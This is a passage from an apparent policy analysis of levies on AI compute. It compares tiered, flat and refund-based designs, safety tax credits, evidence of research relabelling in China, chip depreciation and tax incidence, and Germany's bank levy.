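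A tiered levy can be less safe than a flat one when the leader in a race is also the largest developer. Suppose the levy doubles the leader's price for compute and leaves the laggard's unchanged. This is the same as doubling both prices and then giving the laggard a half-price discount. In the paper's illustration, when θ is very high, that discount makes disaster more likely, so a flat levy on both would be safer than a levy on the leader alone. At somewhat lower values of θ, the safest option is to give the discount only to the leader, which is the opposite of what a tiered levy does. These results apply to rivals in the same race, so they are not a reason to charge a small company that has no prospect of building a dangerous model.

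Favouring the more careful developer is not always safer either. Claim 4 treats a developer as safety-conscious if it believes A is low, meaning that safety is hard to achieve. In the illustration, A is 10. One developer knows this, and its rival believes A is higher. The cautious developer should get the discount if the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, but if the rival is only somewhat too optimistic, it can be safer to give the rival the discount. The conclusion about very optimistic rivals holds only when the danger comes from the winner alone.

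Appendix C of the paper uses another definition, in which the careful developer is the one that would lose more in a disaster. Under this definition, subsidising the less careful developer is often safer. A careless developer that falls behind gives up more safety to catch up than a careful one would, so giving the careless developer a lead removes the pressure to catch up where it does the most harm. But every developer in the model wants to win and values safety only as a way to protect its own payoff. Jensen and colleagues note that a developer that cared purely about safety would behave differently.

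*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a related problem with minimum safety standards, in a model where one company builds a general AI system and others adapt it.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people cut corners when they fall behind. They paired human players, who in each round could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe choice brought a larger immediate reward but added to the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

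The experiment did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 players, a rival's unsafe choice raised the odds of an unsafe reply in the next round by more than 80%. The evidence about falling behind was weaker. When both players had just played safe, those who were further behind made more unsafe choices, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions. The players also risked only their own winnings, while a disaster in Jensen and colleagues' model hurts everyone.

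The claims in that model are less secure than theorems because Jensen and colleagues tested them numerically rather than proving them. A computer program repeatedly adjusted each developer's choice to its rivals' choices until no choice changed, and the researchers accepted a claim if it held at every combination of values they tested. They describe the results as "robust observations about the model's behavior". The model has one input, compute, and one period, so it leaves out research staff and learning over time. No developer can enter or leave the race, though a heavy levy might drive some out. Jensen concludes in a summary that price changes alone are not "especially promising" and that discounts tied to a safety audit would probably work much better.

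### What changes with more rivals and more time

The number of developers can matter as much as θ. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, more resources per company always bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner, but their effect on the chance that AGI then causes catastrophe reverses at a critical number of companies. Below that number, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers can put them into both speed and safety. "The answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources," Dziuda said in UChicago Harris's account of the research (2026).

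A compute levy could thus raise the risk in an industry with few developers and lower it in one with many, even though it slows progress in both. The paper also finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies makes the race faster and more dangerous. Gan similarly calculates a 53% chance of catastrophe with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. A tiered levy that helped small companies become serious contenders might therefore offset some of the benefit of slowing the largest.

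Gan also measures how strongly competition discourages delay. The monthly hazards of catastrophe add up to about 139 percentage points over the 18 months. The total can exceed 100 because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet. A racing lab would accept another month of delay only if it removed at least 8.3 points, but under a rule binding all three labs, removing 0.25 points would be enough to justify the delay. Most of the difference comes from the contest for a commercial prize. Gan set the strength of that contest so that the labs would devote half of their compute to research, so these figures are consequences of the assumptions rather than measurements of how real companies behave.

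The model contains no price for compute, but its equations show how labs might get around a levy on all of it. Suppose the levy halved every lab's chips throughout the scenario. If the labs still gave half of their remaining chips to research, they would finish after 22.1 months. But they prefer the old amount of research and can nearly restore it by taking chips away from customers. With 5% reserved for safety, they could put 95% into research and finish after about 18.3 months. This exaggerates the problem, because customers bring in no money in the model, so labs lose no revenue by abandoning them. Still, it is a reason to prefer Calero's charge on research compute to a charge on all chips.

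Labs respond to safety improvements in much the same way. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Gan finds that they would speed up instead, so the chance would fall only to 66%.

Theorists disagree about whether companies would slow down voluntarily if the shared danger were great enough. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, companies keep racing when there are many of them, even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A catastrophe would also hurt a company that had dropped out, so each may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and calls these conditions a "suicide region". It finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment where the risk of shared catastrophe does not.

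Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about two companies that can watch each other and pause at any time. In their model, safety advances at a fixed rate, and danger arises when the leading system gets ahead of it. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both companies race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety. Racing is then better for both only if it brings a risk of disaster below about 5% a year. Above that level, both would be better off going slowly, but they may still race if each expects the other to. Mutual racing stops being an equilibrium only at higher levels of risk.

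Development costs nothing in this model, so the model does not directly test a levy. A charge that took away part of the extra profit from speed would presumably make restraint attractive at a lower level of risk. But it would not help a company tell whether its rival had slowed down. When companies can hide new capabilities until release, one that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. In a companion model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a company that stops cannot restart, and its rival learns of the decision only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both companies may race until disaster strikes, even though each would stop if the other did. Faster monitoring could then do more good than a higher price for compute.

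A charge on training compute would also do little to discourage a company from releasing a finished model too early, since the company has already paid it by then. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that the advantage of being first to market can lead two companies to release systems that they would have tested for longer if they had acted together. They suggest reducing that advantage and making companies liable for more of the harm they cause, or regulating releases directly where those measures fall short. They also report a finding by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) that an ordinary corrective tax does not produce the best outcome, because a regulator can't observe how dangerous a developer believes its own system to be. Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose rules in two stages, covering experiments first and then public release.

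## Whether safety-focused developers can be spared

A levy based on size alone takes no account of how careful a developer is. A government could lower the bill for developers that do more safety work, but it would first have to decide what counts as safety work and check that developers had done it.

### Five designs and three developers

Suppose again that a unit of research compute is the amount that costs $1bn to rent. A small, careless developer uses one unit a year and does no safety work. Two large developers use ten units each. The careful one devotes one unit to safety research, while the careless one devotes a quarter of a unit, worth $250m. The levy exempts the first five units and charges 10% of the rental price on the rest, so each large developer owes $500m.

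| Design | Small and careless | Large and careful | Large and careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold only | nothing | pays $500m | pays $500m |
| Deduction for safety compute | nothing | pays $400m | pays $475m |
| Half off after passing an outside audit | nothing | pays $250m | pays $500m |
| Higher compute limit for an approved safety case | nothing | pays $500m, may expand | pays $500m |
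| Charge returned in proportion to safety spending | nothing | gains $300m | loses $300m |

The deduction creates a gap of only $75m between the two large developers' bills, because it only exempts safety compute from a 10% charge. It keeps the levy from making safety research more expensive, but the careful developer still pays $400m, and a higher rate would raise both developers' bills.

Jensen prefers an audit discount to a plain change in price. The discount can make a bigger difference, but a rival might cut corners to catch up with the developer that receives it. Because the discount is all or nothing, a developer that has just passed the audit gains no further discount by improving, and one that is far from passing may not try.

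Calero's higher limit would reward safety with compute instead of money. To qualify, a developer would need approval for its safety case, a documented argument that its project is acceptably safe. He expects this to encourage more safety research than companies would do for commercial reasons alone. For example, approval might raise a developer's limit from ten units to 12. If the careful developer values each extra unit at $1.4bn, it gains $300m on each after paying $1bn in rent and $100m in levy. The total gain of $600m exceeds its original $500m bill. But a mistaken approval would let a dangerous developer scale faster.

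None of the five designs reaches the small careless developer. Lowering the threshold would catch it, along with every small developer that is careful.

### Returning the charge

Under the fifth design, the government hands back everything it collects:

refund = total charge × own safety spending / everyone's safety spending

The two large developers each pay $500m. The careful one did 80% of the safety spending, so it receives $800m of the $1bn and ends $300m ahead, while the careless one receives the other $200m and ends $300m behind.

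Sweden has long run a similar scheme for nitrogen oxide emissions from large combustion plants. Coria and Mohlin (2017) explain that it returns the money in proportion to output, so firms that pollute more than average per unit of output make net payments to cleaner ones. They present refunds as a way to make a pollution tax easier to pass. Norway's version is closer to the AI design because it pays companies according to what they spend on cutting emissions.

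A refund could also make it fairer to charge small developers, because one that did enough safety work would get its money back. Suppose the government charged 5% on every unit, with no exemption. The large developers would still pay $500m each, and the small one would pay $50m. After refunds, the careful developer would be $340m ahead, the large careless one $290m behind and the small careless one $50m behind.

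The scheme works less well with only a few developers, because each one's payments noticeably enlarge the pot. In the original example, if the careful developer buys more compute and owes another $100m, it gets $80m of that back. It therefore pays an effective rate of 2% on new compute, and the careless developer pays 8%, instead of 10%. The levy does little to slow the careful developer, which may be acceptable if careful developers are safe at any scale, but not if scale itself is dangerous.

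The incentive to do safety work is also uneven, though it is at least stronger for the developer that is behind. If the careful developer spends another $100m on safety, its refund rises by only about $15m, because it already receives most of the money refunded. The same spending would raise the careless developer's refund by about $59m.

The law would also need to cap refunds. If the two developers together spent only $500m on safety, a $1bn pot would pay them $2 for every dollar spent. They could then profit from worthless research if an official accepted it as safety work.

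### Credits for safety and penalties for failure

A government could instead subsidize safety work at a fixed rate, whether or not it taxed compute. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25% tax credit for safety and security research, but only for spending above the previous year's level. To qualify, developers would also have to publish their findings and maintain a public policy for managing risks as they scale.

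The previous-year rule avoids paying developers for work they would have done anyway, but it does little for those that are already careful. A developer that spends $1bn every year would receive nothing, while one that raises its spending from $250m to $350m would receive $25m. A developer that alternated between spending nothing and $2bn would also average $1bn a year but would collect $500m every second year. A baseline averaged over several years would make alternating less profitable.

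In *Racing to Safety*, the law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a broader package that combines a credit for safety research, tax breaks for customers who buy secure AI products, and the recapture of tax benefits from unsafe developers. They say that AI developers invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. They want to make safety research profitable "without making capability research unprofitable", so their credits, unlike a levy on research compute, are not meant to slow scaling.

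The model for the research credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged American drug companies to develop treatments for rare diseases. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) points out that these companies already had plenty of money, and that the Act's credit worked by changing where they spent the next dollar. He thinks a safety credit could do the same when a research director decides which team gets the next cluster of chips. He notes that OpenAI publicly committed 20% of the compute it had secured to its safety team but gave the team only 1% to 2%.

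The customer credit could affect the small careless developer that the five designs miss. Under Arbel's example of a 10% credit, a business that bought $1m of tokens from certified systems would pay $900,000, so an uncertified start-up would have to cut its prices to compete. The credit would not restrain a developer with nothing to sell yet. It would also increase demand for certified systems, giving their developers more money to spend on scaling.

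In a review of a 2025 draft of the proposal, Doron Narotzki of the University of Akron describes tougher penalties, under which developers would pay escalating surcharges for preventable safety risks and return earlier tax benefits if their systems later caused serious failures. The penalties would fund independent safety research. Having to return tax benefits is a weak deterrent on its own, because a developer that received $25m in credits can lose only $25m, however much harm it does. Surcharges could be larger, but they could prevent a disaster only if the government imposed them before the harm occurred.

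### Rewarding the safe or punishing the unsafe

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards with punishments in a model of a technology race. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost and advances one step, while an unsafe developer avoids the cost and advances s steps, where s is greater than 1. The winner takes a large prize, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been more successful.

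When the prize is large enough, the outcome depends on two levels of risk:

1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers advance 1.5 steps at a time, these levels are a 33% and a 78% chance of disaster. Above 78%, developers choose safety without outside pressure. Between 33% and 78%, they would do better if all of them were safe, but they race unsafely anyway. Below 33%, the extra speed is worth the risk to the developers as a group.

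Han and colleagues then let safe developers influence their rivals. A safe developer can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down or reward another safe one by speeding it up, but either choice reduces its own speed. Punishment works under a wider range of conditions than reward. If it brings an unsafe developer to a complete stop, safe developers gain the advantage throughout the middle range, even if the punisher stops too. A reward helps only if it adds more to the recipient's speed than it takes from the giver's. If it adds 0.5 steps and takes 0.2, the level of risk above which safe developers prevail falls only from 78% to 71%.

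When the risk is low, strong punishment suppresses fast development that would have benefited the developers as a group. Rewards don't have this effect, so Han and colleagues consider them the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is. They think penalties may work better once the risk is clearly high.

That advice may not hold for catastrophes. In the model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, so a 30% chance of disaster can be acceptable. That risk would be intolerable if everyone else suffered too. Rewards also work by making safe developers faster, which conflicts with a levy meant to slow scaling. And developers in the model can see whether their rivals acted safely, whereas a tax authority would have to investigate this.

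### Why safety compute is hard to certify

Safety research uses the same chips as other research, and one experiment can improve both safety and capability. For example, research into why a model sometimes ignores instructions could help prevent dangerous behaviour, but it could also make the model more useful to paying customers. Arbel cites studies in which scores on safety tests rose with general capability, so a developer may appear to improve safety by building a stronger model.

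Jensen and colleagues observe that even if a government could identify careful developers and sell them cheap compute, it could not ensure that they used the compute for safety.

Calero proposes to count compute as research if the company controls it and the results benefit its research in some way. This broad rule leaves few loopholes, but it would make most safety experiments taxable. A deduction for safety work would require officials to distinguish it from other research, which the rule does not require. Calero also suggests a rough check on a company's figures by subtracting the compute used to serve customers from the total. That check cannot separate safety research from capability research, because both are in the remainder.

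A deduction or refund therefore gives developers a reason to relabel their work, reporting it under a category that is charged less without changing the work itself. Suppose the large careless developer reports $750m of ordinary research as safety research. Both large developers then report $1bn of safety spending, and each gets its $500m back. The careless developer has gained $300m without doing any more safety work, which eliminates the careful developer's entire advantage.

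Arbel calls the difficulty of telling safety work from capability work the most serious objection to safety subsidies. He replies that developers already have every reason to invest in capability, so it would be irrational for them to risk their reputations on elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy. This reasonably answers the fear that a safety subsidy would pay for extra capability research. It is less convincing about relabelling capability work as safety work, because that requires no elaborate scheme and a $300m gain is not modest.

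### How Chinese companies relabelled research

China's InnoCom programme is an example of a tax break that depends on the kind of work a company reports. It gives technology companies a lower rate of profits tax if they spend enough on research and development (R&D). From 2008, companies that qualified paid 15% instead of the normal 25%. Small companies had to spend 6% of their sales on R&D, medium ones 4% and large ones 3%.

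These thresholds are notches. A large company with sales of 1bn yuan, profits of 100m yuan and R&D spending of 25m yuan (2.5% of sales) can cut its tax bill by 10m yuan by reporting another 5m yuan of R&D. It can either spend more on research or record 5m yuan of travel and office expenses as R&D.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied tax records from 2008 to 2011 that covered about 300,000 manufacturers a year. Companies' reported R&D clustered just above the threshold for their own size group, but not at the other groups' thresholds. Large foreign-owned companies showed no such pattern before 2008, when they already had low tax rates, but began to cluster at 3% once they lost those rates. In 2011 the programme raised reported R&D by about 25% among large companies near the threshold, 17% among medium ones and 10%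 among small ones.

Chinese accounts list R&D as one part of administrative expenses, so Chen and colleagues looked for relabelling in the other parts. Those other expenses fell sharply at each threshold, though they should have stayed about the same if companies were only doing more research. Among large companies the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. Chen and colleagues then fitted a model in which companies could either do more research or relabel other costs, and estimated that 24.2% of reported R&D was relabelled. The figure depends partly on how they read the drop in expenses. Some companies may have cut other costs to pay for research, or begun to record research that they had previously missed.

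About three quarters of the reported R&D was therefore real, so the programme was still of some use despite the relabelling. Suppose the careless AI developer relabelled at the same rate, reporting $330m of safety spending when it had spent $250m. The careful developer's gain would fall from $300m to about $252m. But AI developers could probably relabel more than Chinese manufacturers did. An auditor can tell laboratory spending from travel spending, but may not be able to tell a safety experiment from a capability experiment that uses the same model and chips.

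Chen and colleagues also find that a threshold can be more cost-effective than a credit paid on every unit of R&D when relabelling is common. Far fewer companies apply under a threshold, so inspectors can examine each one more closely. The leading AI developers are few enough for close inspection under any of the five designs, as long as inspectors don't also have to examine thousands of small companies.

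### Who would certify the work

The five designs require officials to make different kinds of judgement. Officials calculating a deduction or a refund need to know how much a developer spent and whether the work was about safety. Granting an audit discount or approving a safety case is harder, because they need to decide whether the developer or its project is safe enough. Calero argues that a general slowdown may be better than a fight over what counts as "safe enough", because experts disagree about both the danger and the protection it requires. However, his exception for approved safety cases would lead to the same fight.

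Under ARI's proposal, the US Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit and could consult other agencies, including the one that sets technical standards. The credit would cover research on keeping systems under control, but also on data privacy and effective ways for people to work with AI, so ordinary product development might qualify.

In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Arbel (2025) suggests that the IRS could draw on its experience with research credits, require detailed records and use industry benchmarks as they emerge. Narotzki warns that tax officials may lack the technical knowledge to judge claims about AI and might need extensive retraining or outside experts. China's experience suggests that expert help has limits. After 2008, science officials, the finance ministry and the tax bureau jointly certified companies. Chen and colleagues consider this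 an improvement in enforcement, but their estimate of 24.2% comes from the years after the change.

Outside audits of American AI developers were still largely voluntary in late 2026. Arbel acknowledged that April that comprehensive criteria for certifying a system as safe might not yet exist. He would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year. A tax discount would make the problem more pressing, because an auditor's opinion could be worth $250m to a developer. If developers chose and paid their own auditors, they could look for lenient ones. A government could avoid this by assigning auditors and paying them from the levy.

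ARI's publication rule would let other researchers challenge doubtful claims, although developers could withhold sensitive details. But Arbel notes that companies have a reason to keep safety discoveries secret, since rivals can copy them without sharing the cost. A credit would have to be large enough to make up for what a company loses by publishing.

Even perfect records of safety spending would not show whether the work succeeded. Under the returned charge, a developer that solved a problem for $100m would receive a tenth as much as one that spent $1bn and failed. Compute that developers give to independent safety researchers might be the easiest contribution to certify, because the recipients could confirm receiving it and explain how they used it. But rewarding only donated compute would exclude safety work inside the company, where researchers have the closest access to its newest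 models.

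## How high the charge would have to be

A levy's effect on scaling depends on how much it adds to the price of compute, whatever its design. Even a charge of 10% a year on hardware, which sounds heavy compared with most taxes, would hold AI developers back only briefly because they expand so fast.

### From a price rise to a delay

If the price of compute rises by a fraction t, a developer with a fixed budget can buy only 1/(1 + t) as much as before. If its compute would otherwise have multiplied by g each year, it reaches each level late by

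delay = ln(1 + t) / ln(g) years

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold annual growth, a tax that doubles the price of compute delays developers by about five months.

Other measures of compute grow more slowly, so the same tax delays them longer. OpenAI's total compute has grown about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year.

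| Price rise | Delay if g = 5 (training runs) | Delay if g = 4 (OpenAI's compute) | Delay if g = 2.5 (chips sold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.0 months | 1.2 months | 1.8 months |
| 25% | 1.7 months | 1.9 months | 2.9 months |
| 100% | 5.2 months | 6.0 months | 9.1 months |
| 400% | 12 months | 14 months | 21 months |

Training compute may soon grow more slowly anyway. Part of its growth came from longer runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and no other source of growth made up the difference, g would fall to about 3.6, and doubling the price would delay training compute growth by six and a half months.

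A constant tax delays growth in compute only once. Compute then goes on multiplying by g each year from a lower starting point, so slowing the pace requires a tax rate that keeps rising. A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. A tax that cancelled this improvement would have to reach 49% after one year, 122% after two and 231% after three. Even then, training compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year, because spending on training runs grows that fast. Halving the pace, so that compute doubled every ten months instead of every five, would take a tax of 124% after one year and about 1,000% after three.

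The charge would delay a given capability less than it would delay a given amount of compute, because methods keep improving. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, doubling the price delays that capability by only about three months. This estimate leaves out the effect of having less compute for finding better methods. In Gan's model, which includes that effect, halving research compute delayed the final milestone by about four months.

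### What a year of holding chips costs

How much a levy on holdings would raise prices depends on what it already costs to hold chips for a year. Epoch AI has modelled a typical one-gigawatt data centre owned by a large American cloud company. It spreads the cost of equipment over the years with a capital recovery factor, the yearly payment per dollar of equipment that recovers the purchase price over the equipment's life and gives investors a return. For servers and networking, the factor is 0.24. A 10% levy would therefore raise the yearly cost of a dollar's worth of servers from 24 cents to 34 cents, or by 42%.

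Compute also needs buildings and electricity, which a levy on hardware would not cover. The whole data centre costs $8.5bn a year, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* attributes 60% of that to servers. This implies about $21bn worth of servers, on which a 10% levy would be $2.1bn a year. The levy would raise the price of compute by 25%, which amounts to a delay of less than two months.

Even that amount is due only in the first year. With the same depreciation as in the worked schedule, the levy averages 6% of the purchase price a year over five years. At that average, the price of compute rises by about 15% and the delay is one month.

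When g is 5, the price would have to be five times as high to cause a delay of a full year. The data centre's owner would have to pay a levy of $34bn a year on $21bn of servers, or about 160% of their purchase price. Few companies would buy chips on those terms, so a levy that high would work much like a ban.

The result also depends on how long chips last. If they last three years, the data centre would cost about $13bn a year, and the first-year levy would add 16% to that. If they last seven, it would cost $7bn a year, and the levy would add 30%. Large cloud companies write their hardware off over five or six years, but Fortune (2026) reports an estimate that the hardware loses its value in about three, and Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts its useful life at one to three years. Amazon recently cut its own assumption for some AI hardware from six years to five, according to Blockworks'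 *The useful lives of machines*.

Second-hand prices suggest that the shortest estimates are too pessimistic. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on building systems from discarded chips, found that Nvidia's A100 still sold for $1,900 in March 2026, nearly six years after its release. That was 84% below its original price. The older V100 had lost 99% of its original price after almost eight years. The shortage of new chips may have propped up these prices.

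Developers could also offset the levy by getting more work out of each chip. *Stranded Compute in AI Inference Workloads* (2026) estimates that paying for equipment makes up 87% of the cost of running models for customers. Equipment costs the same whether the chips are busy or idle, and the paper finds that pooling demand from unrelated sources could recover much of the output lost to idle chips. A levy on holdings would make idle chips more expensive. A developer that responded by getting 15% more work from its existing chips would cancel out a 15% price rise.

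### When chip makers pay the levy

These calculations assume the levy doesn't change the price of chips. Who bears a tax, which economists call its incidence, depends on supply and demand. When supply can't change, the seller tends to bear it.

For example, a chip might sell for $40,000 and cost $12,000 to make, a margin of 70%. Over five years, the levy totals 30% of the purchase price. If the factories are already producing all they can and buyers will pay no more than $40,000 including the levy, the maker has to cut its price to about $30,800. It still earns $18,800 on each chip and sells as many as before, so the levy takes money from the chip maker's shareholders without reducing the world's supply of compute.

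Conditions in 2026 partly fit this picture. Epoch AI reports that supply was tight and that the hourly price of a GPU had risen about 30% by May. Calero also describes the industry as already short of compute. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, adds that the suppliers of turbines, transformers and wire would need new factories, which pay off only if demand lasts 10 to 30 years.

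Chip makers also have room to cut prices. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) applies Nvidia's margin of about 70% to the $20bn of servers in a gigawatt data centre and gets $14bn, or $2.8bn a year over a five-year contract. That is more than the first-year levy of $2.1bn, but the margin figure is probably too high, since servers contain parts that Nvidia doesn't make. Google's suppliers have less room to cut prices, because Google designs its own chips and pays its manufacturing partners a margin that is typically lower than Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI.

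However, supply is not fixed for long. If the levy reduced suppliers' profits for years, they would have less reason to build factories, and total compute would eventually grow more slowly. Rapid growth in chip sales does not show how much sales would respond to a lower price.

A tiered levy also leaves some buyers untaxed, and chip makers can sell to them instead. If supply is fixed and all buyers respond equally to price, chip makers bear a share of a small levy equal to the taxed buyers' share of the market, and the taxed buyers bear the rest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A charge on those two alone would therefore fall mostly on them, and some of their chips would go to other users. But if they came to use 80% of the world's compute, which a simple extrapolation puts within five years, chip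 makers would bear about 80% of the charge.

The choice of taxpayer matters for the same reason. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so a levy on hardware owners would fall first on cloud companies, which own much of the world's supply. Because the levy would cover so much of the market, chip makers would bear more of it. A charge on the research compute of a few developers would be harder to pass back to chip makers.

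### What developers could absorb

The formula assumes that a developer spends the same amount whatever compute costs. That is the case of an elasticity of 1. If the elasticity is some other number e, the delay is

delay = e × ln(1 + t) / ln(g) years

With g at 5, doubling the price delays a developer by 2.6 months if its elasticity, e, is 0.5, but by more than ten months if e is 2. A developer that would buy the same compute at any price has an elasticity of zero, so the levy does not delay it at all.

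Anthropic looks closer to the low end. It spent nearly $10bn on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI finds that this spending is growing fourfold a year. A 25% price rise would add about $10bn to a yearly bill of $40bn, but Anthropic's spending already grows by 25% every two months. Its revenue was reportedly approaching $45bn a year by May, up from $9bn at the start of the year. It also agreed to pay xAI up to $15bn a year to rent data-centre capacity, possibly at a large premium. It spent less than $15bn on compute in all of 2025.

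The 30% rise in rental prices offers a rough test, since a 10% levy might add about as much. Leading developers kept expanding as prices rose. But their own demand probably caused much of the increase, so it can't show how they would respond to a tax. Epoch AI concluded in August, using Anthropic as its example, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

The companies that build the data centres have less spare cash. Yearly spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1tn in 2026. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Once that happens, a company that wants to keep building has to pay a new levy out of savings, loans or share sales.

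Blockworks cites a report by Azeem Azhar that puts revenue from AI compute outside China at $25bn in the first quarter of 2026, against $21bn of depreciation. That leaves $4bn, or $16bn a year at that rate, before other costs. If companies write their equipment off over five years, that depreciation implies equipment that originally cost about $420bn. Even if the equipment had lost half its value, a 10% levy would collect $21bn, which is more than the $16bn left after depreciation. Owners would have to raise rents, pay less for chips or build less.

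The levy would most constrain a developer that can't raise more money. If it raised the price of compute by 25%, a $10bn budget would buy only as much as $8bn did before. A rival with advertising profits could pay the extra and buy as much as before. The levy would slow the developer with less cash, even if that developer was the more careful one.

### Germany's tiered levy on banks

Germany has tried a tiered levy meant to price a danger to everyone else. After the 2008 financial crisis, it wanted large banks to bear some of the harm that their collapse would cause and to pay into a rescue fund. From 2011 it charged them on their liabilities other than customer deposits and equity, which were largely money borrowed on financial markets. Buch, Hilberg and Tonzer (2014), in *Taxing banks*, describe these bands:

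| Taxable liabilities | Yearly rate on that band |
|---|---|
| Up to €300m | 0% |
| €300m to €10bn | 0.02% |
| €10bn to €100bn | 0.03% |
| €100bn to €200bn | 0.04% |
| €200bn to €300bn | 0.05% |
| Above €300bn | 0.06% |

A bank with €400bn of taxable liabilities owed about €179m, plus a small charge on its derivatives. The law capped the total at 20% of yearly earnings, but a bank with no earnings still had to pay 5% of the calculated bill.

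About 77% of banks paid nothing because they had too few taxable liabilities. Large commercial banks and the central institutions of the savings banks and credit unions paid about 79% of the levy. The amount a bank paid was much more closely related to its size than to how cautious it was. Across all banks, the levy's correlation with total assets was 0.79, while its correlation with a standard measure of the capital cushion against losses was close to zero.

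Buch and colleagues compared banks that paid the levy with banks that didn't, before and after it began. Parliament based the first charges on the 2010 accounts, so banks could not rearrange their affairs in time to avoid them. In 2011 total lending at the taxed banks was about 6% lower than the comparison predicted, and they paid firms about half a percentage point more interest on new deposits, which were exempt from the levy. Interest rates on new loans did not change significantly.

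The taxed liabilities barely changed between 2011 and 2012, and banks did not cluster just below the €300m threshold. Such a small response is unsurprising at such low rates. If borrowed money cost a bank 2% a year, the top rate of 0.06% would raise that cost by only 3%. Banks may also need longer than a year to change how they fund themselves.

The estimated fall in lending is less certain. Only 17 of the 162 banks in the main comparison were exempt, and they were smaller than the others. The same method gives a fall of about 42% for the 21 commercial banks alone, far too much for a charge of a few hundredths of a percent to cause. An earlier version of the study, which Buch and colleagues released in June 2014, found no effect on lending or interest rates at the average bank. It also found that the most heavily taxed banks paid lower deposit rates, the opposite of the later result.

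The levy raised only €1.8bn in its first three years, against a target of €70bn for the rescue fund. Low rates and the earnings cap both contributed to the shortfall. Buch and colleagues calculate that the levy raised €529m in 2011 and would have raised €1.9bn without the cap. The same cap would nearly cancel a levy on AI developers that make no profit. An unprofitable developer with $50bn of hardware would owe $209m under the invented schedule, instead of $4.18bn.

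## How far compute and capital are interchangeable

The invented schedule is based on the hardware that developers own, whereas Germany's levy was based on what banks owed. Counting cash as well would raise the bill for the developer with $5bn of chips and $45bn in cash from $80m to $4.18bn. Whether that is fair depends on how quickly a developer can turn cash into working chips, how easily it can turn chips back into cash, and whether spending on researchers or data can substitute for compute.

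### How fast money becomes compute

For much of 2026, money did not buy compute at short notice. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. That spring the investor Tunguz relayed reports that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, had raised its prices by 20% and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three. He also quoted OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, as saying the company was passing up projects because it lacked compute.

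Buyers sometimes cannot get chips even when they offer more than the market rate. In early September, one customer in China offered 100,000 yuan a month for each server of H100 chips on a three-month rental and found no supplier, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*, a review of Chinese rental prices. The highest rent in that market's index was 87,000 yuan. American export controls make China a special case.

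The premium for immediate delivery gives a rough idea of how much buyers will pay to avoid waiting. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026) reports asking prices of 14.1m yuan for a high-end server delivered later and up to 18m for one in stock, a premium of up to about 28%. The servers differ in configuration and no completed sales confirm the prices, so the true premium could be quite different.

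Cash can also lose buying power during the wait. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that the list price of one Nvidia workstation GPU rose from about $8,565 in March 2025 to $16,000. A company that held cash over that period could buy 46% fewer of them at the end. Large technology companies secure supplies through long-term agreements, so Google may be able to turn $1bn into compute sooner than a start-up could.

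Once the chips arrive, they still need buildings and power. Shanghai Metals Market's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* calls power infrastructure a key constraint in China, because expanding the grid takes longer than expanding computing capacity. A large data centre itself takes about two years to build.

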